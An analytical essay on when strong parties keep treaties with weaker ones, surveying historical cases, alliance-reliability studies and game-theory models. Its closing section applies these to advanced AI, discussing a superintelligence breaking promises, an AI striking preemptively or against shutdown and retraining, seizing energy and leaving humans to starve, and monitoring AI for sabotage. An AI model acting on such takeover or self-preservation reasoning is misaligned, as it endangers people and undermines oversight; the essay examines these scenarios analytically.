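Russia plainly broke its promise. Britain and the United States are harder to accuse of breaking theirs, since they had never promised to defend Ukraine. In 2022 they did much more than the memorandum required, probably because they feared what Russia would do next if it won.

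### When a guarantor acts

Britain went to war over Belgium but not over Luxembourg, whose neutrality the powers had guaranteed in 1867 and which Germany invaded on August 2, 1914. British ministers had explained soon after signing that the guarantee was collective, so no power had to act unless the others did too. If one guarantor became the attacker, the rest were free to do nothing. Luxembourg also had no coast and mattered much less to British security, so it is unclear from this case whether the wording or the strategic interest made the difference. Both factors worked against the Armenians, since six powers shared the duty and none of them had enough at stake to act alone.

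A guarantor must also be able to reach the place and know when a breach has occurred. A published race law or an army crossing a border is easy to recognize. Romania's method was harder to punish because each rejected citizenship application was minor, and the government could always say it was still considering the others.

Even a willing guarantor can do little through an institution where the accused state has a veto. The League Council could act for Bernheim because Germany abstained, but Russia vetoed Security Council action on Ukraine.

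Finally, guarantors are more likely to act while they still need something from the party they protect or can withhold something from the party they monitor. The powers could have refused to recognize Romania until it made its Jews citizens. Three governments negotiated with Ukraine in 1994 because it had nuclear warheads, but Ukraine had handed those warheads over to Russia almost eighteen years before Russia took Crimea.

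## How often strong parties kept their word and which safeguards held

The table grades single promises, since a strong party may keep one part of a treaty and break another.

| Promise | Time to first serious breach | Grade | Main safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens to the Delian League, 478/7 BC: independence | Within 10 years | Broken | Allies' fleets, which most gave up | Allies became subjects |
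| Athens to its second league, 377 BC: no garrisons or tribute | About 20 years | Partly kept | Allied fleets, rival powers, written penalties | Several members left |
| Rome to Carthage, 149 BC: freedom and land | Months | Broken | None | Rome destroyed the city |
| East India Company to Awadh, 1801: remaining territory | 55 years | Broken | None | Annexation |
| Britain to the Indian princes, 1858: no more annexations | None by 1947 | Kept | Fear of revolt, usefulness | States survived under close British control |
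| India to the princes, 1950: privy purses | About 20 years | Broken | Constitution and court | Parliament amended the constitution |
| United States to the Six Nations, 1794: land and yearly goods | 1 year for land | Partly kept | Federal control of land sales | Cloth still arrives, but New York bought much of the land |
| United States to the Cherokees, 1835: western homeland | About 60 years | Enforced late | Courts | Reservation recognized again after 2020, mainly for criminal cases |
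| United States to Washington tribes, 1854–55: fishing | Unclear | Enforced late | Courts | Half the catch |
| United States to the Sioux, 1868: Black Hills | 7 years | Broken | Three-quarters signature rule | Sioux refused the court's award |
| The Crown to the Anishinaabe, 1850: rising annuity | After 1875 | Enforced late | Courts, constitution | Billions of dollars |
| The Crown to Māori, 1840: land and chiefly authority | Within 10 years | Enforced late | Tribunal, from 1975 | Settlements worth a small part of the loss |
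| Ottoman sultan to France, 1740: trading privileges | 58 years, in wartime | Not graded | Other powers' support | Ended in 1914 |
| Britain to China, 1842: leave Zhoushan once paid | None | Kept | None obvious | Troops left some months late |
| United States to China, 1880: laborers may return | 8 years | Broken | Courts | Supreme Court upheld the breach |
| Japan to Korea, 1904: independence | 21 months | Broken | American good offices | Annexation |
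| Romania to six powers, 1878: equal rights for Jews | About 1 year | Broken | Guarantors | Nearly all Jews still lacked citizenship |
| Germany in Upper Silesia, 1922: minority rights | 11 years | Partly kept | League, possible Polish retaliation | Race laws suspended until 1937 |
| Finland to the Åland Islands, 1921: self-government | None in 105 years | Kept | League, Sweden, islands' veto | Self-government grew |
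| Prussia, later Germany, to Belgium, 1839: neutrality | 75 years | Enforced late | Guarantors | Britain fought, and Belgium regained its independence |
| Russia to Ukraine, 1994: borders | 19 years | Broken | Assurances | Sanctions and weapons, but no allied troops |

The Ottoman promise has no grade because the Ottomans were the weaker party by the time they ended it. Of the other twenty promises, the stronger party broke nine outright and kept three. We can't use these counts to estimate how often strong parties keep their word, since treaties often become famous for being broken.

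The table is better evidence that strong parties don't always cheat as soon as they can. They seriously breached eight promises within about ten years, but those to Awadh, the Cherokees and Belgium each held for more than fifty.

### How often allies fight as promised

Political scientists have measured compliance much more systematically for military alliances. They take a list of wars, find the allies that had a treaty duty to act, and check whether they did what they had promised.

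*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that alliances were reliable 74.5 percent of the time, using data that ended with the Second World War. Early studies had found that states honored only about a quarter of their alliances. The 2000 study took into account what each treaty required, since some promise only neutrality or consultation and many apply only to certain enemies or regions.

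Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the data to 2003 and found that allies honored only 50 percent of their commitments, with a sharp drop after 1945. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, reports that their rate for defense pacts, in which states promise to help each other if attacked, was 41.18 percent. Her figures imply that allies honored 36 of 59 defense commitments (61 percent) before 1945 but only 6 of 43 (14 percent) afterwards.

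Some of this drop may come from the way Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted. To count as honoring its commitment, an ally had to contribute at least 1,000 troops or lose at least 100 in battle, so sending weapons was not enough. When El Salvador and Honduras fought in 1969, the United States had defense commitments to both. It stayed out, and this was counted as two violations, though it could not have fought for one ally without fighting the other.

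The data also leave out alliances that prevented a war. Storm calculates that 53 percent of the defense alliances active before 1945 were tested in war, compared with 19 percent afterwards. According to *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, unreliable alliances are especially likely to become targets. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are reliable, and enemies attack 5 of those 80 but 15 of the 20 unreliable ones. Allies would then honor only 5 of the 20 tested alliances, or 25 percent, even though 80 percent of all alliances were reliable.

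The newest estimate is higher again. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) find that over two hundred years, states honored about two-thirds of the alliances that wars called into effect. They find that states were less reliable after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

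None of these rates separates alliances between equals from alliances between strong and weak states. The closest evidence is about shifts in power. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* cites earlier work by Leeds in which changes in military capabilities, up or down, were among the strongest predictors that a state would violate an alliance in wartime. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, similarly conclude that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege, not on domestic institutions.

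### Why these rates do not transfer

A high rate of compliance may show only that states sign treaties they already intend to follow. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people do not, comparing the two groups' health afterwards will not show whether the drug works.

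Her example was Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. In data for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted it restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, and the others did so in 76 percent. In earlier research, Beth Simmons had credited the commitment with a substantial effect.

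But von Stein found that much of the change came before countries signed. About four years beforehand, the share of these countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. Countries close to signing behaved much like those that had already signed, partly because the IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions. After adjusting for unmeasured differences, such as how much a government valued liberal economic policies, she concluded that the legal promise did little by itself.

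Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that treaties can attract states that already intend to comply, but argued that this selection does not prove a treaty had no effect. The treaty can still make those states less likely to change their minds.

Selection effects also make it hard to tell whether an unequal treaty caused the strong party to keep its promises. Few settlers wanted the Cherokees' western homeland at first, so the United States might have left it alone for decades without any treaty.

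Alliances are also a poor guide to land cessions. An ally often has its own reasons to fight the common enemy, and if it abandons its partner, that partner may still have an army and can refuse to help next time. A people that has ceded its land usually has much less to withhold. The rate at which states honor alliances therefore probably overstates how often strong states keep guarantees of land. It could understate how often states make small yearly payments, which cost much less than a war.

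There seems to be no representative count of promises to much weaker parties, so nobody can say what percentage of them strong parties kept. The 368 United States treaties with Native nations would be a good place to start one. For each promise, researchers would need to record:

- what the stronger party promised, for how long, and which side had to perform first
- how much power each side could use locally at signing, and how this changed
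- what keeping the promise would cost the stronger party as land, resources or strategic needs changed
- which safeguards existed in each year, including any that the weaker party had given up
- when the first serious breach came, including evasion that left the text in force, and whether anyone later made good the loss

A study of how often strong parties kept their word should count a promise that has held for ten years as ten years without a breach, not as a permanent success. To learn whether treaties helped, it would also need to compare peoples who had treaties with similar peoples who had none.

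### Which safeguards held

The weaker party's military strength did the most to prevent breaches, followed by rival powers and then economic usefulness. Outside guarantors and sympathizers had mixed results. Courts seldom prevented a breach but did the most to repair one, and a written text did little unless somebody could enforce it. This ranking is a judgment from a few well-known cases, many of which had several safeguards at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

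Weaker parties fared better while they could still fight. Athens let Chios, Rhodes and Cos leave its second league after failing to defeat them, and Rome's Italian allies won citizenship by revolting. Māori kept most of the North Island for about twenty years after signing the Treaty of Waitangi. Carthage and Awadh disarmed under agreements with stronger powers, which later broke their promises. But arms were not always enough. Thasos and Mytilene still had fleets when they revolted against Athens, and both lost. The Sioux forced the United States to abandon a road in 1868 but kept the Black Hills for only a few more years.

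A rival power can restrain a strong party without promising the weaker one anything. Britain's presence in Canada gave the early United States a reason to negotiate with Native nations, and Siam survived partly as a buffer between British and French colonies. But rivals have their own priorities, and Sparta failed to save Thasos, Mytilene or Melos from Athens. Korea lost this protection when Japan defeated China and then Russia. In China and Japan, most-favored-nation clauses weakened the protection by giving each foreign power the concessions that others won.

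Being economically useful did more to help weaker parties survive than to keep them independent. The Bosporan kings lasted more than three centuries under Rome because they cost Rome less than an army would have. Diodotus argued that Athens should spare the people of Mytilene for the revenue they would provide, but Athens could collect that revenue as easily from subjects as from free allies. The East India Company annexed Awadh even though Awadh had lent it large sums.

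Outside guarantors did well in the Åland Islands, where Finland had little to gain by breaking its promise. The League of Nations also got Germany to suspend its race laws in Upper Silesia, though Poland's ability to retaliate probably helped. Britain fought for Belgium but could not prevent four years of occupation. Guarantors did little for Romania's Jews or the Ottoman Armenians, and the United States did nothing for Korea.

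Sympathizers inside the stronger party could stop a breach if they had the authority to block it at the time. The East India Company's directors blocked one of Dalhousie's annexations, and New Zealand's Parliament voted down the Treaty Principles Bill after mass protests. Other sympathizers lacked the power to stop one. William Sleeman's advice did not prevent the annexation of Awadh, and the senators who opposed the Treaty of New Echota lost by one vote.

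Courts did little for treaty peoples in the nineteenth century. Worcester won his case, but the Cherokees still lost their land, and American judges later let Congress break promises to the Kiowas and to Chinese laborers. The court victories that helped treaty peoples came more than a century after the treaties. Even then, American judges protected treaty rights more effectively against state governments, as in the Washington salmon case, than against Congress. In India, the constitution and the Supreme Court delayed the end of the government's payments to the princes by only about a year.

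Nearly every promise in the table was in writing, including most of the broken ones, so writing a promise down was not enough to secure it. Congress ignored the three-quarters rule in the Sioux treaty even though it was exact. Vaguer terms, such as the "heirs" of an Indian prince, let the stronger party choose the meaning. Writing helped more when the weaker party could act on it directly, as Athens's allies could under the second league's ban on Athenian landholding.

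## Why a strong party keeps an agreement it could break

The United States still delivers the cloth it promised the Six Nations in 1794, yet it took the Black Hills within nine years of guaranteeing them to the Sioux. Simple models from economics and political science help explain such differences. In these models, a strong party cares only about its own gain but sometimes does better by keeping its word.

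### One gain against many losses

Suppose a strong party can gain *g* by breaking an agreement. If it does, the weaker party stops cooperating for good, and the strong party loses a benefit *b* in every later period. The strong party also values later benefits less, multiplying them by δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. If δ is 0.9 and a period is one year, a benefit of 10 is worth 9 today if it comes next year and 8.1 if it comes the year after.

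The lost benefits are worth δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). The strong party therefore does better to keep the agreement if

δb/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

Suppose the strong party would gain 50 from a breach. If the weaker party's cooperation is worth 10 a year to it, its discount factor δ must be at least 50/60, or about 0.83, for it to keep the agreement. If that cooperation is worth only 1 a year, δ must be at least 50/51, or about 0.98. A government with a δ of 0.95 would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second.

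Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end anyway. If δ is 0.95 and the agreement has a 10 percent chance each year of collapsing for some other reason, the effective weight is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is barely enough for the strong party to keep the agreement even when *b* is 10.

The Ottoman sultans profited from European trade every year, so *b*, their benefit from keeping the agreements, was large. After a cession, *b* is often close to zero because the weaker party has already handed over the land. After the Sioux ceded land, the discovery of gold in the Black Hills greatly increased *g*, the United States' gain from breaking its treaty, while the Sioux had little to withhold except peace.

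The threat to stop cooperating works only if the weaker party survives the breach. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a duel. Neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, however long they expect to live side by side, because the betrayal may kill him. Carthage was in much the same position in 149 BC, after it had given Rome hostages and surrendered its weapons.

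### A party that is about to grow stronger

The calculation above assumes that the balance of power stays the same. Fearon and Powell studied what happens when both sides can see it changing.

Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80 a year. The older power has an 80 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 percent chance from next year on. Both sides know this. Both also value income a year from now at 0.9 times the same income today (δ = 0.9), so an income of 1 a year forever, starting now, is worth 10.

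- **Fighting now.** The older power can expect 80 percent of 80, or 64 a year, which is worth 640.
- **Waiting.** The rising power can offer at most the whole 100 this year. From next year it could expect 56 a year from a war, so it will not settle for less, and the older power can get at most 44. Waiting is therefore worth 100 now plus 396 later, or 496.

The older power attacks, although both sides would prefer a permanent split of 70 to 30. That split would be worth 700 to the older power and 300 to the rising one, compared with 640 and 160 from a war. But the rising power cannot credibly promise to keep to the split, because by next year it could get 56 a year by fighting and would have no reason to accept 30.

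A smaller shift would not cause a war, because in this example the older power fights only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 50 percent. Powell derives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. The Pequots of New England reasoned this way before their war with the English in 1637. Kades quotes William Bradford, a founder of Plymouth Colony, who wrote that the Pequots warned the neighboring Narragansetts that the English would spread over the country and take it from them. The Narragansetts did not join the Pequots.

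The rising side can ease the problem by giving the older power more up front. In the example, an extra 144 this year would make waiting as good as war for the older power, and the rising power would still be better off. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell mentions loans and foreign aid as ways to do this. He also doubts that power often shifts as sharply as the mathematics requires, since a declining state can usually spend more on weapons.

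Māori could not have offset mass immigration by buying muskets. But few people in 1840 foresaw that immigration, so Māori had little reason to fight before it happened.

### Raid or trade

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) tries to explain why Americans sometimes bought land from Native nations and sometimes fought for it. In Kades's summary of their account, the price depended on how each side expected a war to go.

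Suppose a tract is worth 100 to either side, and settlers would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war for it. The war would cost the settlers 30 and the Native nation 10. The settlers can expect 50 from fighting (80 minus 30), so they would pay up to 50 for land worth 100. The nation can expect 10 (20 minus 10), so it would accept any price above that. Any price between 10 and 50 leaves both sides better off than a war.

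If both sides know these numbers and can hold their own people to a bargain, they should not fight. Early wars were destructive enough to make buying land attractive. Kades reports that King Philip's War damaged or destroyed over half of Plymouth Colony's towns in 1676 and killed one in twelve of its adult men.

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaty-making ended. AccessGenealogy reports 1,065 actions between regular troops and Native people from 1866 to 1891.

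Anderson and McChesney put part of the blame on the standing army that the United States built up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards they could lobby the federal government to send soldiers at the taxpayers' expense.

In the example, if taxpayers cover the settlers' cost of 30, the settlers can expect 80 from fighting and will pay no more than 20. The range of acceptable prices shrinks from 10–50 to 10–20, although a war would still waste 40. So a subsidized army makes land cheaper. It also makes war more likely, because a small misjudgment can now prevent a deal. The range may disappear if those who decide on war gain from it, as officers did when battles brought them promotion.

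The army probably explains only part of the change:

- International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, dates the period of frequent treaties and few battles only to about 1830. Treaty terms had also become harsher in the 1820s, as Spirling found, well before the Mexican War.
- The end of treaty-making in 1871 did not end negotiations over land.
- The army shrank for a decade after 1867, according to a military history hosted by ibiblio, and many Americans opposed a large standing army.
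- Settlement had reached the Plains, where Anderson and McChesney themselves thought that nomadic peoples without central governments were harder to negotiate with.

The federal treasury also paid for the land, so settlers had not been bearing the full price of a peaceful purchase either.

### Bargaining under threat

Kades argues that American negotiators mixed raid and trade rather than choosing between them. When the Miamis held out for a better price, William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, threatened to "extinguish the council fire." James Gadsden admitted that the Seminoles would never have accepted their 1823 treaty without believing that the United States could and would force them to. In 1790 officials cited the refusal of some Wabash River nations to negotiate as a reason for sending troops against them.

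Kades illustrates the bargaining with a small game in which peace creates gains worth 10. The first number in each cell is the American share and the second is the Native nation's.

| | Native nation is tough | Native nation is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| United States is tough | 2, 0 (war) | 9, 1 |
| United States is conciliatory | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If the United States can convince the nation that it will not give way, the nation does better to accept 1 than to fight and get nothing. The nation could in principle use the same tactic, but American negotiators had more practice. Harrison made thirteen treaties between 1803 and 1815, while a leading chief might negotiate two or three in his lifetime. American officials also kept records and gathered information about each nation's strength, which made the United States harder to bluff.

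In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo model settlers and a Native nation bargaining over land. Before the negotiations, the settlers choose how much violence to use, and the nation chooses how strongly to resist. The settlers then make an offer, which the nation accepts or rejects by going to war. In the model, settlers use violence to lower the price of land, and activism that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the price. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied the treaties themselves and also concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

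A threat that made the weaker party sign a treaty can work again after the signing. The strong party may then have no need to break its promise, because it can make the weaker party sign a worse treaty, as the United States did with the Seminoles in 1866.

### Reputation and its limits

A strong party may keep a promise because other partners are watching. Suppose again that a breach gains 50, δ is 0.95 and the weaker party's cooperation is worth only 1 a year. The strong party would lose only 19 by giving up that cooperation, so it would cheat. But if the breach also made others more suspicious, and the strong party lost another 2 a year as a result, its total loss would be 57, which is enough to make it keep its word. Britain was in this position with the loyal Indian princes after 1857.

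Concern for reputation restrains a strong party only if its other partners think it might break its agreements with them too. Fearon notes that a state can build a reputation if it expects to face enough similar situations. In 1878, a year after taking the Black Hills from the Sioux, the United States paid Britain $5.5 million for access to Canadian fisheries, under an arbitration award that many Americans thought far too high. Britain had a powerful navy and a large trade with the United States, so it had little reason to expect the same treatment as the Sioux.

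Concern for reputation can also make a strong party treat a weak one worse, because a leader may care more about looking tough than about looking honest. Fearon points out that a state may choose a destructive war over a concession that would make it seem unwilling to fight. The Athenians gave this kind of reason for refusing to let Melos stay neutral.

### Law, conscience and self-restraint

Voters can punish leaders who break a public commitment. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. The threat of it protects a weaker party only when the voters care about that party. Georgia's voters wanted the Cherokees' land, so a politician there risked more by defending the federal treaties than by defying them. A court can help when the voters don't care, but only if the government obeys its rulings.

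Some officials keep promises simply because they think it is right. Kades gives this motive little weight, arguing that Americans would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper. His claim is hard to disprove because he counts lives, risks and time as costs, so almost any restraint can be explained as a way to avoid them. Still, the clearest signs of conscience in the treaty record involve small sums, such as the extra seven years of payments for the Poncas' mill.

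The political scientist John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that restraint can serve a strong state's own interests. A state that has just won a major war could dominate weaker states, but coercing them takes resources, and its advantage will probably shrink. It may do better to accept institutions that limit its power if weaker states then cooperate willingly. Ikenberry thinks the United States did this after 1945, when it gave its allies a say through NATO and other bodies. The country's open political system helped, because allies could see decisions coming and lobby against them.

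In Ikenberry's account, a leading state wants rules that will outlast its advantage. A state that expects to keep growing has less reason to limit itself. This may be one reason the United States treated western Europe after 1945 so much better than it had treated Native nations a century earlier. It also badly wanted European help against the Soviet Union. Even with these allies, its restraint had limits. In 1971 President Nixon ended the American promise to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, without consulting them, once it had become too expensive to keep.

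### The Compacts of Free Association

The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau have about 200,000 people between them and no armed forces. They were part of a Pacific territory that the United States administered for the United Nations after the Second World War. Under the Compacts of Free Association, the United States defends them, gives them economic aid and lets their citizens live and work in America. In return, it can operate military bases there and keep other countries' forces out.

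The United States has largely done what it promised. The Congressional Research Service's *The Compacts of Free Association* (2025) reports that the Marshall Islands received $690 million in grants and Micronesia $1.54 billion from 1987 to 2003. Congress then extended the aid for twenty years, and in March 2024 it approved a third term through 2043 for both states and Palau. The new package is worth $7.1 billion, an average of about $355 million a year. That equals 40 percent of the three states' combined annual GDP, which E&E News' *US gives billions to island nations tackling climate and China* puts at $880 million.

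Congress has often been late to approve funding. In 2010 Palau signed an agreement to extend the aid it receives, but Congress did not authorize full funding until fiscal year 2018. Smaller yearly payments continued in the meantime. In the winter of 2023–24 the Marshall Islands and Micronesia depended on three stopgap laws. Once Congress approves a term, however, the money comes from mandatory or permanent appropriations, which do not need a new vote every year.

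The repeated game explains this record fairly well. The aid is a tiny part of American spending, and the United States gets something valuable in return every year. It tests missile defenses at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and the three states' waters are larger than the continental United States. China has also been courting the three states. In December 2023 Kurt Campbell, the nominee for deputy secretary of state, warned senators that Chinese officials would fly in immediately if Congress failed to fund the Compacts.

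Palau made the original bargain under some pressure, though. Its constitution banned nuclear weapons unless 75 percent of voters agreed to allow them. The United States made Palau's independence depend on voters giving that permission, and the Compact took effect only in 1994, eight years after Congress first approved it.

Marshall Islanders have a more serious complaint. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests at Bikini and Enewetak atolls between 1946 and 1958. According to the Congressional Research Service, some estimates put the amount it has since provided for damages, cleanup, resettlement and health care at about $600 million. The Marshall Islands claims roughly $3 billion in uncompensated damage. The first Compact settled all claims in return for a $150 million fund. A tribunal set up under that settlement later awarded far more than the fund could pay, and the United States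 refused to make up the difference. The 2023 agreement includes a $700 million trust fund, less than a quarter of the claim, which the Marshallese government says it will use for people affected by the tests.

The United States paid in full the settlement it had agreed to, but that does not make the amount fair. The Marshall Islands had accepted the settlement while seeking independence from the United States, which had carried out the tests and held much of the information about the fallout. The Compacts are also weaker evidence of good faith because the settlement had removed most of what could have been their most expensive obligation.

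The economic aid runs only through 2043, while American base rights at Kwajalein last until 2066, with an option for twenty more years. If competition with China fades, the United States could let the aid end without breaking a promise. The Marshall Islands would still have to host the base, though it receives separate payments for that.

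## What carries over to agreements with advanced AI

The United States has kept paying the Marshall Islands partly because it wants the missile range at Kwajalein. Writers on AI disagree about whether humans would have anything comparable to offer an AI that had become much more powerful than them, and whether the AI would keep an agreement even if they did.

### The last round of the game

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would break a promise to share the universe's resources with humans, because it probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake and humans could no longer punish it.

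The first reason depends on an account of where human honor comes from. People who deal with each other repeatedly gain from a good reputation, but evolution could not easily produce people who kept their word only when doing so benefited them. A general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve. Developers train AI systems very differently, by adjusting a huge set of numbers until the system performs well, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this has little chance of producing the same distaste.

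Historical treaties cannot be used to test this claim, because every party to them was human. But human honor often failed to prevent treaties from being broken, so even an AI with humanlike scruples might be a risky partner. For example, the officials who guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux came from a society that valued keeping one's word, and the United States took the hills anyway.

The second reason comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players can punish cheating only in a later round, so cheating in the last round goes unpunished. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the Europeans who drove Native Americans off treaty land were, from their own perspective, in the last round. They also had no spotless reputation to lose.

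This describes the taking of the Black Hills well. It fits India after 1857 less well. Britain could have annexed any one prince's state, but hundreds of other princes would have noticed. A superintelligence dealing with humanity as a whole might have no such observers. Other powerful AIs could fill that role, but only if they thought that its treatment of humans predicted its treatment of them. Britain, for example, did not conclude from what the United States did to the Sioux that it would be treated the same way.

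*If Anyone Builds It* concedes in its footnotes that some European factions mostly kept their deals, and that many rulers generously rewarded even foreigners who had supported them. It attributes this to large differences in how people experience honor. If that is why strong parties kept their promises, we can learn little about AI from these examples. But many of the promises they kept also required little of them, such as Finland's promise of self-government to the Åland Islands, and that might matter to an AI too.

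The disagreement is then about whether a superintelligence would keep an agreement that requires only a small sacrifice. Leaving humans one planet would take a tiny share of its possible resources, but *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that it would refuse even that if it got nothing in return. The United States does deliver the Six Nations' cloth for very little in return, but it has laws, officials and voters who care about old promises, and a superintelligence might have no equivalent.

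### A promise nobody can check

Suppose an AI company learns that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the company's own AI. The company's AI badly wants a deal, so it offers to stop the competitor and treat humans well afterwards if the company lets it grow.

In this example from *If Anyone Builds It*, the deal fails even if the AI can bind itself, because humans can't tell whether it has done so. It could be lying, or sincerely wrong about what it will want once it is far more intelligent. It could offer the company tools for reading its mind, but the company would have to trust the tools.

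The same problem can ruin the market for used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that the car works. If only half the sellers are honest, the chance is 50 percent, however badly the buyer needs a car. A car is then worth $5,000 on average, so the buyer doesn't buy, and the honest sellers lose their sales too.

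The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has studied how this could be solved in principle. In 2014 it described FairBot, a simple program that reads another program's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is written differently.

No party to a historical treaty could read the other side's intentions directly. The envoys of Mytilene had to guess what Athens would do from how it had treated Naxos and Samos. If humans could reliably read an AI's intentions, they would have a better safeguard than any in the treaty record. But they would need to predict the decisions of the superintelligence that the AI might become, which is much harder than checking whether it is being honest today.

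Partial inspection could still make smaller deals possible. A company can verify a security flaw that an AI reveals without knowing why the AI revealed it. Redwood Research suggests keeping records of an AI's actions and judging later, with better tools, whether it sabotaged its work. This would give the AI a reason to behave well now, provided it expected humans to stay in control long enough to check.

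Inspection is dangerous if humans trust it too much. A company that relied on a faulty test of an AI's loyalty might give up its other safeguards, believing it no longer needed them. The Carthaginians, by contrast, knew that Rome had given them no security when they sent their children as hostages.

### Trade with AIs of moderate power

Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights as a restraint on a wide middle range of AIs, those that might win a conflict with humanity but would risk losing it. This range excludes AIs that humans can reliably control and AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI to receive rights can already overpower humanity at little risk to itself.

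They start with a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack here means an attempt to disable the other side permanently, so for humans it includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are only illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

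Humans and AIs each get more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

Contracts add the option of enforceable trade. In the example of the buyer and seller, each trade that a court can enforce is worth 3 to each side, and trades can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

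This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade is worth slightly less than the one before, the total has a ceiling. A side that values the next trade at 0.999 times the current one cannot gain more than 3,000 in total, however long trade lasts. The factor must be above 0.9994 for the total to exceed 5,000.

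Frequent trade can meet this condition. A side that values next year's gains at 0.95 times this year's needs about 86 such trades a year. So the argument still holds, but only if trade is frequent or valuable and both sides expect it to last. If humans expect to replace an AI within a year, promised gains from decades of trade are worth little to it.

Peace is also only one of two stable outcomes in the game with contracts. If either side expects an attack, it still does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore favor granting rights before AIs are dangerous, as a sacrifice that shows humans intend to cooperate.

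They cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. But many useful trading partners in the treaty record lost their independence. Their model assumes that an attack ends the benefits of trade, but Athens could still collect money from the allies it had subdued, and the East India Company did not lose Bengal's revenue by taking power there. If an AI could force humans to work for it, or humans could retrain an AI to work for them, the winner would keep much of what it used to pay for.

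Bengal also illustrates how trading rights can make a weak party dangerous. The Company was no threat to the Mughal emperor in 1717, when he confirmed its right to trade in Bengal duty-free. Forty years later, the Company chose Bengal's ruler. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI of moderate power might similarly use its rights to gain wealth and capabilities until it no longer had any reason to cooperate.

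Their remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use computing power. They would deny AIs rights to privacy or unrestricted copying. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI would lose something valuable if it attacked.

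These duties would work only if humans enforced them before the AI became too powerful to be held to them. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal ordered the East India Company to stop fortifying Calcutta. When it did not comply, he captured the city, but the Company retook it within months and helped to overthrow him the next year.

### What humans could still sell

All this assumes that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work. She would save $200 by paying a slower accountant $300 to do them.

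An AI might hire humans for the same reason. If computer chips were its scarcest resource, it could pay humans to maintain its machines and use the chips for something more valuable. But if energy were its scarcest resource, humans would compete with it, since they need energy to live. In that case, Salib and Goldstein expect the AI to take the power supply and leave humans to starve.

North American history fits this distinction quite well. European fur traders needed Native hunters, so they had a reason to leave them on their land. Farmers wanted the same land without the people living on it. Members of a Native nation still had useful skills when the farmers came, but they could not sell enough labor or furs to outbid the farmers for the land. Comparative advantage explains why both sides can gain more from trade than from no trade, but it does not show that the stronger side would gain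 more from trade than from taking what the weaker side owns.

An AI that wanted neither human labor nor human land would have less reason to rob humans than a settler had. It might still harm them by using up their air, water or sunlight for something else.

### When would a superintelligence steal?

Thompson (2025) thinks people are too quick to assume that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* models one that cares nothing for humans but wants zinc, which they own and produce. He considers four settings, each worse for humans than the one before.

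In the first, human governments can still punish the AI. It trades if it expects the punishment for stealing to outweigh the gain. The threat is believable only if humans would be better off punishing the AI than letting it keep what it stole.

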